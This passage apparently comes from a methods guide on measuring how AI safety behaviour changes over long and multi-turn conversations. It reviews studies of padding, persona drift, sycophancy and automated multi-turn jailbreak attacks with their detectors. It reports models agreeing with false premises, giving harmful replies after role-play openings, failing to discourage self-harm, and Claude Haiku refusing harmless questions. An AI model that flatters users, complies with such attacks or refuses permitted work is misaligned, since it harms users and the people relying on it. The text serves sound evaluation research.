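| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested |

These questions were harmless, but a study that used the same text as padding for harmful requests and counted only refusals might have reported that Claude Haiku became much safer at 128K tokens. Agreement with the false premises stayed at or below 8.3% in every condition, so the extra refusals did not replace a comparable number of sycophantic answers.

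Claude Haiku refused 70.4% of the false-premise questions at 64K tokens, and forgetting does not fully explain this. Up to that length, every model still recalled at least 98% of the facts when asked straightforward questions. Haiku could find the facts but often declined to use them to correct the user. A recall test would have missed this, so the harmless control needs to make demands on the model similar to those of the safety test.

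Eliav used a different set of questions at each length, so one difficult question could look like an effect of length. As a check, the models also answered the same 20 questions of each type, taken from the shortest text, at every length. Refusals still rose with these fixed questions, but an apparent improvement in Gemini's recall between 256K and 512K tokens did not appear.

A model can also score well on a measure of harm because it has lost ability. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The models have to infer a harmful aim from scattered information, and a judge then checks whether the reply fulfills it. A model that never worked out the aim would pass this check as easily as one that recognized it and refused. The test also includes requests with an explicit aim, which helps to distinguish these two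 cases.

The judge may itself fail on long inputs. *LongGuard* crosses eight lengths, five positions and two kinds of filler to find out when safety classifiers fail. Adding filler also dilutes the harmful passage, so a classifier might miss it because it is a smaller share of the text, not because the text is long. The control is to repeat the harmful passage until it fills the whole text. If the classifier still misses it, dilution can't be the reason. In a padding study, the tester can usually avoid the problem by showing the judge only the request and the reply, because the judge doesn't need the filler to decide whether the reply is safe.

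### The same task in one message or in several

Dividing an instruction into turns can matter a lot on ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including math, coding and summarizing. They gave 15 models the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in one message, or one piece per turn.

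With the list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did little damage. With one piece per turn, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with a single complete message. It fell even though a model could have several tries at a task, since each conversation continued until the first correct answer or until the pieces ran out.

The number of turns made little further difference. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into from two to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with two pieces, and using more pieces had no major additional effect. A straight line through performance at turns 1 and 8 would wrongly suggest a gradual decline.

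They also tried adding a final message that repeated all the pieces. Scores are averages over four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces repeated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, as in the second, the final message contains everything the model needs, so the remaining gap of 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini comes from the conversation before it. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it. A model that conceded something to a harmful request early on might stick to that concession in a similar way, but these experiments did not test that.

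Most of the loss was in reliability. Over ten runs of each instruction, the score of the best runs fell by an average of 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. If refusals behave like this, a model may handle a late request well in one run and badly in the next. In a safety test with one run per conversation, some of this variation would then look like differences between requests.

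The earlier conversation could make the model less safe through its content or its length. To separate the two, Li and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" in two ways. One version used the word once per reply, and the other repeated it to match the original reply's word count. Comparing these two neutral versions measures the effect of length, and comparing the longer one with the original conversation measures the effect of content. They chose the candidate conversations before seeing any results from the longer version, and 264 had valid results in all three versions. Because the replies were matched by word count, their token counts can still differ.

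Replaying Salmani and Lewis's saved conversations with both kinds of replacement would separate the effect of the earlier replies' length from that of their content.

### Equal length, different content

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 400 harmful requests alone, with random words, with unrelated documents and with documents on the subject of the request. The three kinds of added text were equally long. All four models compared were least safe with the related documents, while random words and unrelated documents had about the same effect. The differences were large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but small for the two Llama 3.1 models.

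Lu and colleagues then varied the length of the related text. The two GPT models became much less safe as it grew from nothing to 500 words, and changed little after that. The Llama models kept getting worse up to the longest texts, of more than 8,000 words. The short versions kept the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful subject, so the text added later was mostly less relevant. They conclude that content matters more than length for the GPT models. Length seems to matter more for the Llama models, so a result from one family of models does not apply to another.

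Their headline comparison overstates the decline because it scores requests with long text more strictly. A request with long text counts as safe only if the model replies safely twice, once with the request before the text and once with it after. A request without the text needs only one safe reply. The table shows how much the stricter rule alone could lower the measured safety rate if the two replies were independent and each as likely to be safe as the reply without the text.

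| Model | Safe without the text | Safe twice, if the text had no effect | Safe twice, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The rule could account for up to 9 of the 12 points that Claude 3.5 Haiku lost, 19 of GPT-4o's 33 and 19 of Llama's 61. These are upper limits because a request that gets a safe reply in one order tends to get a safe reply in the other. A fair comparison would report the safety rate for each order separately.

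*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a crossed design among tests of more recent models. It tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on questions that were each written for a particular invented user and meant to tempt the model into agreeing with a doubtful claim. It measured the rate of inappropriate agreement, which is how often a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The same questions were asked after different kinds of text.

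| Text before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, math and coding | −1.45 points |
| 32,000 tokens that include a user's personal conversations | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| Profile, then the 32,000 unrelated tokens | +2.42 points |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of the same user's conversations | +3.53 points |

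Length alone made the models slightly less sycophantic. Personal conversation of the same length made them more sycophantic, even when it belonged to a different invented user. A single paragraph had a larger effect than either. According to Eliav, a 2026 study by Prasad with 80,433 trials also found that the kind of filler affects sycophancy much more than its length does, and that length has a reliable effect only in smaller models.

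The table also gives an estimate of the effect of distance. The profile added 6.97 points when it came directly before the question. It added 3.87 points to the effect of the unrelated text alone (2.42 + 1.45) when that text came in between, so its influence fell by almost half. The profile was a system prompt, which is also where developers put safety instructions. Those may lose influence with distance too, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this. They used only one length of added text and did not vary the number of turns within it, so the experiment can't show where a length effect might begin.

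Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead of filler. The conversations came from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their chatbot use. The researchers replayed excerpts of up to 20 messages to newer models, then did so again with more of the original conversation in front. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

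Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same type of behavior, to see whether the models were only copying earlier replies. After this adjustment, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and the rate of replies about a relationship with the user by about 6. The added messages lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm. The adjustment covers only the chatbot's own behavior, not what the users wrote, including their delusions, so the remaining effect could still come from content rather than length. Running the same excerpts after 350 neutral messages would test that.

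Selection can also affect these results, because users decided how long the recorded conversations were. Moore and colleagues counted an excerpt at a given length only if it had that many messages before it. The results with 350 extra messages therefore come from the late parts of long conversations, while the starting rate also includes excerpts from short conversations and the early parts of long ones. Moore and colleagues also plotted results for a uniform sample, which removes this difference by keeping the same excerpts at every length.

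## Measure persona drift with the same questions at every point

A chat model's reply depends heavily on what the user has just written. If a user asks for a bug fix at turn 1 and for comfort at turn 30, the replies will differ in tone even if the conversation has not affected the model. A tester can remove this difference with a probe, a fixed question asked at several points in the conversation. Probes are especially useful for measuring persona drift, a model's shift away from its usual assistant character, because a change of character is harder to recognize than a refusal.

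*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an early study by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) that found significant drift within eight rounds when two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other. That study tested characters assigned by the system prompt. The default assistant character comes from training, so testers checking it for drift have no written description to compare the replies with.

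### How studies score drift

| What the study scores | How | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judged replies | A second model rates each reply on a scale | The judge's own standards |
| Word features | A program counts hedges, stated preferences or length | The format the user asked for |
| Distance between answers | A program compares each answer with the first one | Any new information in the answer |
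| Internal activations | A program reads the model's internal numbers during the reply | The subject of the latest message |

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, adapted Li's method to simulated clients who seek advice. They asked each client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at later turns. They converted every answer into an embedding E, and measured drift between the first answer A_0 and the answer at turn t as

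1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t)).

Identical answers score zero, and the score rises as the answers differ more in content. A client would therefore count as having drifted if the adviser had relieved their worries. The study's main dataset also ends each conversation at a natural stopping point, such as a goodbye, so its late turns come from clients who still had something to discuss. For the drift test, Luo and Laban capped each conversation at 20 messages.

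Probes can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models gave stable, in-character answers when asked directly, but showed less and less of the assigned character in open conversation. A thorough test therefore scores ordinary replies as well as answers to the probes.

### How Lu and colleagues compute the Assistant Axis

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in these activations that separates the usual assistant from other characters. It studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

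They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, with five different instructions per role. A judge filtered out replies that did not express the role. For the replies that fully did, they averaged the activations over all tokens at a given layer, which gave one list of numbers per role. They then had the model answer the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is

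(average activations as the assistant) − (average over the role-playing lists).

Lu and colleagues place a new reply on the axis by averaging its activations and measuring how far the average extends along it. A lower value means the reply is less like the assistant's usual ones. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end also made the models take on other identities more often.

A reply's position is somewhat related to how safe the next reply is. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues used 2,750 opening turns to put the model in different roles, then followed each one with each of 440 harmful questions in separate runs. The position of the first reply correlated with the share of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15–27% of the variation. First replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Distance from the assistant is still a crude warning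 on its own, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far away and the demon gave more harmful replies.

### Conversations that may have ended early

For longer conversations, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four categories: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The three models being tested mostly stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing, and moved away from it during therapy and philosophy, regardless of which model played the user.

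Each point on these curves averages only the conversations that reached that turn, and Lu and colleagues dropped points with fewer than 10 conversations. A late point could represent from 10 to 100 conversations. The simulated user's instructions allowed it to end a conversation only as a last resort. The paper's appendices do not report how many conversations ended early, or why.

A later analysis uses 15,000 user messages per model, but 1,200 conversations (100 for each pairing of four subjects and three users) would contain 18,000 if all had run for 15 turns. If 15,000 is the complete count, a sixth of the possible turns are missing. If the same number of conversations also ended after each turn, about two-thirds would have reached turn 15.

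A short calculation shows how much early endings could explain. Let D be the fall in the plotted position by a late turn, and s the share of conversations that reached it. If the average over all conversations had not fallen, those that ended would have to be closer to the assistant end than the surviving ones by

D / (1 − s).

If two-thirds survived, this is three times the measured fall, which is hard to believe. If only 10% survived, it is 1.1 times the fall, so selection could plausibly explain the whole curve.

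Early endings can't explain a difference that already exists at turn 1. On a closely related measure, some therapy and philosophy conversations started further from the assistant end than the others. Lu and colleagues also assigned the subjects in advance, so the gap doesn't come from which users chose to discuss their feelings. Early endings could still have widened the gap, for example if therapy conversations ended sooner when the model stayed businesslike. Publishing the number of conversations at each turn would largely settle whether they did.

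### What the latest message can predict

Lu and colleagues also converted each user message into an embedding and tested how well it predicted the position of the next reply. The embeddings accounted for 53–77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

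The two figures fit together if accumulation plays no part. Suppose that a reply's position depends only on the latest message and random noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the positions that two consecutive messages predict. The latest message then accounts for this share of the variation in the change:

R² × (1 − ρ)² / (2 × (1 − R² × ρ)).

If R² is 0.65 and ρ is 0.55, the result is 0.10, as in the study. Users who stay on one subject could easily produce such a correlation.

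If each message instead pushed the model some distance from its current position, the message should predict the change in position better than the position itself. Lu and colleagues found the reverse. But this test would not detect a small push of the same size at every turn, whatever the user wrote. The first figure may also overstate the influence of the individual message. The data combined all four subjects, so an embedding could predict much of the position by doing little more than distinguishing messages about code from messages about grief. Comparing messages within the same conversation would avoid this problem.

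One of the study's examples shows that drift can reverse. An opening message cast Qwen as a criminal, and Qwen's position moved far from the assistant end. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the position returned to the usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

The message also depends on the history, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A user who receives a warm, personal reply may write something more personal next, and that message may draw an even less assistant-like reply. The regression attributes the whole effect to the message, even though the earlier reply helped cause that message. Measuring the history's influence requires keeping the message fixed and changing what came before it.

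### Asking the question on a copy

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed questions to measure persona drift in 57 recorded work sessions from 29 donors, who had used Claude Code and Codex CLI, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands for the user. At set points, Ding and colleagues copied the session so far, added a fixed question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. The question never entered the original session, so it couldn't affect later measurements.

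Their main set has five questions about the model as a programmer, such as its favorite programming language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer on a scale from 0, for a model that simply states a preference of its own, to 3, for one that answers fully as an assistant. Ding and colleagues also asked the questions after filler with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. Their drift gap is

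(average score after filler) − (average score after the real session).

In one pair of answers, the model said after filler that it had no personal preferences but chose Python after the real session. That choice is harmless, and Ding and colleagues warn against using the gap to rank models by safety.

They first tested 23 models on a single Claude Code session of 9,643 messages, testing nearly all of the models at 12 places in the session. The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of the models. Neither who developed a model nor whether it was trained for step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of its gap.

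| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 both have a gap near zero, but for different reasons. Llama answered much like an assistant in both conditions. Opus scored below 1 even after filler, so it had little room to fall. A report that gave only the gaps would make both models look equally stable.

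Claude wrote the replies in this session, so most of the 23 models were continuing another model's work. Their gaps partly measure how readily they adopt Claude's style, and sessions containing their own replies might have affected them differently.

The size of the gap also depends on the questions. Among six models with large gaps, the average gap was 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user, but only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?" On five factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models. Real sessions therefore changed how the models talked about themselves without making their answers worse in general.

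The results of Ding and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed in character while coding, but the two studies measured different kinds of answers. Lu and colleagues scored the replies to coding requests, which call for an assistant's answer, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about preferences. A session could change the preferences a model states without changing how it replies to coding requests. The studies also used different models and session lengths.

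### Drift that appears early and then stays level

In the larger test, Ding and colleagues measured all 57 sessions at every tenth of their length, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering. The gap averaged 0.165 points. It was already present at the first tenth, and it averaged 0.041 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first third. Across 169 places where the program had summarized older text to save space, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

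In the 9,643-message session, the first tenth ends after more than 960 messages, so Ding and colleagues took closer measurements near the start for four Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 points after a single message. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five messages, but one of 0.68 points by message 25. Opus 4.1 never showed a clear gap. For some models, drift does build up, but it does so within the first few dozen messages, too early for measurements at every tenth to catch.

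The main measurements also used a window of only about 30,000 characters from each session, so late copies generally contained no more text than early ones. This alone could hide an effect of accumulated length. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with the full text, and the gap changed by 0.01 points from start to end (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.18). A large build-up is therefore unlikely, but the interval does not rule out a moderate one.

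The particular history made little difference. Shuffling the session, or replacing it with an unrelated real session, changed the score by less than 0.02 points on average. If a chain of small concessions had caused the drift, breaking up the chain should have reduced it. Real working text in general seems to cause the drift, so this is a history effect only in a broad sense.

Meaningless filler text may also have lowered the score. The published summary reports a gap of 0.200 points relative to filler and 0.684 relative to a fresh chat. If both comparisons used the same sessions, filler alone lowered the score by about 0.48 points, more than twice the further drop from real content. The drift gap measures only the effect of content because it subtracts the score after filler. Users who compare a long session with a fresh chat will notice a larger change.

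### How much the judge matters

Five judges from different model families rescored the 57-session test. The average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 points, so even its direction depended on the judge. Sonnet 4.6, the original judge, gave the highest figure. The average across all five was 0.037 points, about 1% of the scale.

The judges agreed better on comparisons between models. All five found larger gaps for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a later run with the original judge, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain all of the 1.19-point difference between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the gap for Fable 5.1 is about as large as the disagreement between judges.

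Some apparent disagreement between judges is sampling noise. In a small check with five answers per condition, Haiku 4.5's gap was +0.80 with Sonnet 4.6 as judge and −0.20 with GPT-5. With 125 answers per condition, the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82. For DeepSeek V3, both judges' scores gave a gap of −1.00 in the small check, but +0.44 and +0.54 with more answers and a different provider. The first provider had returned some empty replies, so agreement between judges does not protect against bad data.

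Measures that need no judge provide a partial check on the judge's results. Ding and colleagues counted hedges, expressions of preference and other features of the wording, and the counts separated drifted answers from assistant-like ones much as the judge had. But a reply can contain fewer hedges without being any less safe, so these counts confirm a change in style but are weak evidence of a change in safety.

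Activations and judged replies can also give different results. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations at one layer back toward the assistant end of the axis that Lu and colleagues had published. The position recovered, but the judged score got slightly worse. Lu and colleagues had more success keeping the position from falling below a set level at several layers, which reduced harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60%. The position on the axis is therefore useful evidence about the model's state, but it can't replace scoring the replies.

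### Selection that remains in donated sessions

Comparing a real session with filler at the same point removes one kind of selection, because both scores come from the same session. The average over sessions still depends on who donated them and which ones they chose. The donors came disproportionately from one professional network, and the three largest donors contributed 23% of the sessions. People may also prefer to donate sessions that went well, so if drift makes sessions unpleasant or unsuccessful, the donated ones would understate it.

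Dividing each session into tenths keeps the mix of sessions the same along the curve, unlike in a plot by turn, because every session contributes to every tenth. But the sessions had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. Since the first tenth ends at about turn 3 in the shortest session and turn 248 in the longest, the curve can't show what happens by a particular turn, such as turn 40.

Where each tenth falls also depends on when the user stopped, which the model's behavior may have influenced. Suppose drift began right after turn 50 in every session, and annoyed users stopped at turn 60 while patient ones continued to turn 500. Drift would first appear in the ninth tenth of the short sessions and the second tenth of the long ones. Grouping conversations by final length has the same problem. Measuring at fixed turn numbers avoids it, provided the tester runs every conversation that far.

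### Where conversations between models settle

If drift levels off, the model may have reached an attractor state, a pattern of behavior that conversations tend to enter and stay in. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude toward exchanges of symbols.

Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, or 10 for Claude Opus 4.5, and converted the replies into embeddings. The replies of different models began in a similar region and gradually moved apart, toward a region typical of each model. The same pattern appeared when both copies had a neutral role, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. Every debate had a set length, so early endings can't explain these results.

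Their separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between the final replies of two models, A and B, by the spread of A's own replies. With W_A and W_B for the spreads and d for the distance between the two centers, the score works out as

1 + (W_B + d²) / W_A.

Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate, but the formula gives more than 1 even if the two centers coincide. If the spreads are also equal, it gives 2, and four of the eight models in their table score below 2. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence for model-specific end regions.

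When two different models debated, they influenced each other's style to different degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A simulated user can therefore cause some of the drift that a tester attributes to the length of the conversation. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three simulated users from different developers.

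### When a reminder comes before the measurement

In Leins and colleagues' experiment, drift did not level off. Four models played students with ADHD who described their school day to a friend. All 1,200 conversations ran for 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, four judges who had not seen the assigned description rated how strongly the student's latest replies showed ADHD symptoms. In the conversations without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 54.

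Early endings can't explain this fall, but a change of subject might. The judges rated only what the student expressed, so moving from a difficult lesson to weekend plans could lower the score even if the model would still have described the symptoms when asked. An assigned character may also need more support from the conversation than the default assistant does.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a short general reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Sending reminders only after a measured drop worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. Instructions tailored to the behavior that had changed slowed the decline by 87%. But the model that wrote those instructions received the judges' ratings for each symptom, so its instructions targeted the same items that later determined the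 result.

The timing of a reminder affects what a tester measures. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals with a full reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 across intervals without one. Some of that difference comes from the steep decline before the first reminder, but a tester who measured only right after reminders would still underestimate drift.

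These reminders lost their effect partly because the program removed them after one reply. Ding and colleagues left their reminder in the context, and its effect was still strong about 100 messages later. The reminder, which stated that the model had no preferences and demonstrated a short answer, raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. Even a brief change of subject can therefore make a model look more like an assistant, which is another reason to ask probe questions only in copies of the conversation.

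### A protocol for measuring drift

1. Assign the subjects and the last turn before the test, and run every conversation to that turn. If users are simulated, use models from at least two developers.
2. Copy each conversation at fixed turn numbers, with several points near the start, such as turns 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Ask each question on a separate copy and discard the copy afterward.
3. Use the same questions at every point. Include some about the model's character, some simple factual ones as a control, and some harmful requests or crisis messages if the claim is about safety.
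4. Ask the same questions in a fresh chat, after filler with the same number of tokens and turns, and after an unrelated real conversation of the same length.
5. Score the ordinary replies too, in case drift appears only when nobody asks about it.
6. Use judges from different developers and hide the turn number and the condition from them. Check a sample by hand for empty or truncated replies.
7. Publish the scores in every condition, along with the number of conversations and valid replies at each turn.

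If F_t is the average score after filler at turn t, and R_t the average after the real conversation, the growth in drift since turn 1 is

(F_t − R_t) − (F_1 − R_1).

This subtracts the effect of length, as far as the filler reproduces it, and any gap that the opening turn had already caused.

Such a test needs many answers. With 25 answers per condition, Ding and colleagues' confidence intervals typically extended about 0.4 points either way. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 16 times as many answers, or 400 per condition at each point. Most of them should come from additional conversations rather than repeated answers in the same ones.

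## Compare recorded conversations of equal length

A researcher with only usage logs can't extend the conversations that ended early or replace their content with filler of equal length. They can still match on length, by comparing only conversations, or parts of conversations, with the same number of turns. Researchers do this in three ways, and each estimates something different. As before, Y_t marks a refusal at turn t, and S_t marks that the conversation is still going at turn t. L is the conversation's last turn.

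| What the researcher does | Quantity plotted at turn t | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts every conversation at turn k | E[Y_t \| S_t = 1], up to turn k | What users who are still present encounter |
| Keeps only conversations that reached turn k | E[Y_t \| S_k = 1] | Change within conversations that lasted at least k turns |
| Groups conversations by final length | E[Y_t \| L = k] | Change within conversations that ended at exactly turn k |

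Cutting conversations off at turn k doesn't change the mix of conversations at earlier turns, so it produces the usual plot without the later turns. The other two methods keep the mix the same at every turn, but they include or exclude early replies based on what happens later in the conversation. None of the three gives E[Y_t], the refusal rate at turn t if every conversation had continued.

Medical researchers face the same choice when patients die during a study. *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) gives an invented example of four people who take a yearly test of mental ability from the age of 70. One stays at 90 points, one declines from 84 to 74 by age 75, and two decline and die before 73. The average among the living rises from about 81 points to 82, although nobody improves. When the four are grouped by survival, the two survivors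 lose an average of 1 point a year and the two who die lose 9.5.

Those slopes are accurate because, in the example, no single test result causes a death. But in a chat, a single refusal can make the user leave.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query*, which measured how users spread information over their messages, used two of these methods on the same commercial conversations. It followed 187 conversations with at least five user turns and found that the median share of the user's vocabulary that had appeared so far rose from 24.5% after turn 1 to 86.8% after turn 5. It also compared conversations of different final lengths and found that the last message contained a median of 54.5% of the user's vocabulary in two-turn conversations and 18.2% in those with five turns or more. Only the first result measures change within the same conversations, and that change may not be typical, because the 187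 were 28% of the 670 conversations studied.

### An attack detector that mostly counted turns

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows that length can dominate a comparison between successful and failed attacks. Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 simulated attacks against four open-weight models, using one automated method that adapts over several turns. A judge scored every reply, and an attack ended at its first success or after eight turns. The attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack lasted all eight.

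Ozmen and Majumdar tested whether the course of a conversation shows that an attack will succeed. They treated each conversation as a path from one message's embedding to the next, and measured features such as the path's total length and the distance between its ends. They then trained simple classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones.

The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Turn counts alone could produce an AUROC of 0.991. If a share s of the successes came at turn 8, scoring shorter attacks higher would give an AUROC of 1 − s/2, which is 0.991 if s is about 2%.

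Withholding the number of turns from the classifiers made almost no difference. The path gets longer with every message, so path length became the most important feature instead. A researcher therefore can't remove the influence of conversation length just by leaving out the turn count.

Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only attacks with at least six turns and used the first six turns of each. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and embedding type. With only the first two turns of these conversations, it was 0.61. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 with six turns and no better than chance with four. The paths therefore contain some weak early information about the outcome. With all six turns, about 70% of the classifiers' alarms were false.

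### The matched conversations are also selected

The six-turn set contains 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% are successes. The published percentages allow a comparison with the full set.

| | All attacks | Six-turn set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | about 5,237 | about 641 | 12% |
| Failures | about 2,288 | about 2,285 | nearly 100% |
| Success rate | 69.6% | 21.9% | |

Matching removed roughly 88% of the successes and almost none of the failures. The score of 0.65–0.70 therefore measures how well the classifiers separate failures from unusually slow successes. This set can't show whether fast successes would be easier or harder to tell apart from failures in their first two turns.

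The selection also affects an estimate of how much length matters. Ozmen and Majumdar convert each AUROC to a distance between successes and failures,

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This gives 3.35 for all attacks and 0.74 for the six-turn set. Since 0.74² is 4.9% of 3.35², they attribute the other 95.1% to length. The calculation assumes that the shape of the path separates fast successes from failures exactly as well as it separates slow ones. If fast successes are easier to recognize by shape, 95.1% is too high. Length clearly accounts for most of the original score, but the decimal place suggests more precision than the data support.

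The mix of target models also changed. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, 69% against Llama 3.1 8B, and about 80% against the Mistral and Qwen models. These rates average almost exactly 69.6%, so each model probably received about a quarter of the attacks. If so, GPT-OSS-120B accounts for about 43% of the failed attacks. A classifier could do somewhat better just by recognizing which model wrote the replies. Repeating the analysis separately for each model would remove this advantage.

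Recorded conversations of equal length can come from different numbers of tries. The attacker could discard a refused exchange and try again, up to twice per attack, and the records omit the discarded exchanges. Six recorded turns may therefore represent as many as eight tries, and a refusal rate calculated from these records would be too low.

The matched set is a poor test of a live monitor, because at turn 2 nobody knows whether an attack will last six turns. The published figures imply that well over a third of the attacks still running after turn 2 later succeeded, compared with 21.9% in the matched set. A fairer test would be to take the first two turns of every attack still running at that point and predict which ones later succeed. All the conversations would then have the same length, and they would be chosen using only what had already happened.

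Stopping at the first success can also make the models look safer as conversations go on, as it did in the earlier tests that used this rule. About 61% of the attacks succeeded in the first five turns, so an attack that had not yet succeeded had an average chance of about 17% on each turn. Of the attacks that reached turn 6, 21.9% succeeded in the remaining three turns, or about 8% per turn.

Ozmen and Majumdar advise researchers to report results with and without length matching, and to use the gap to measure how serious the problem is. Reporting both is useful because the 0.991 alone would have been badly misleading. But the gap reflects both the loss of length information and the removal of particular conversations. These two effects can cancel out, so a small gap doesn't prove that there is no problem. Researchers should also publish how many conversations with each outcome they kept,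 and the score obtained from turn count alone.

### When the groups have no lengths in common

Some datasets have no attack and comparison conversations of equal length. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) examined CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. All 750 conversations with a gradual attack had three turns, and all 1,050 comparison conversations had one. The number of turns alone therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A risk score that Mishra and colleagues designed reached 0.9999.

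Mishra and colleagues removed the difference in length by replacing the comparison conversations with 132 harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. The risk score's AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning the harmless chat had the higher risk score in about 92% of pairs. They explain that one part of the score rises whenever the subject changes, which happened more often in the harmless chats.

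The drop shows that the score detected gradual attacks poorly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Many of the original comparison conversations were direct attacks, while the new ones were harmless and came from a different source. Mishra and colleagues avoided the length problem in their own benchmark by giving every conversation eight user turns.

### A constant model with a false rise

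In the earlier two-group example, the model has an 80% chance of refusing at each turn in half of 1,000 conversations and a 20% chance in the other half. After a refusal, 50% of users leave, compared with 10% after an answer. Keeping only the 700 conversations that reached turn 2 replaces the false fall in the refusal rate with a false rise, from 36% at turn 1 to 45% at turn 2, as happened with the conversations that reached turn 10.

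Grouping by final length makes the rise larger.

| Final length | Conversations | Refusal rate at each earlier turn | Refusal rate at the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 300 | none | 83% |
| 2 turns | 196 | 48% | 80% |
| 3 turns | 131 | 43% | 77% |
| 5 turns | 64 | 33% | 70% |
| 10 turns | 17 | 18% | 59% |

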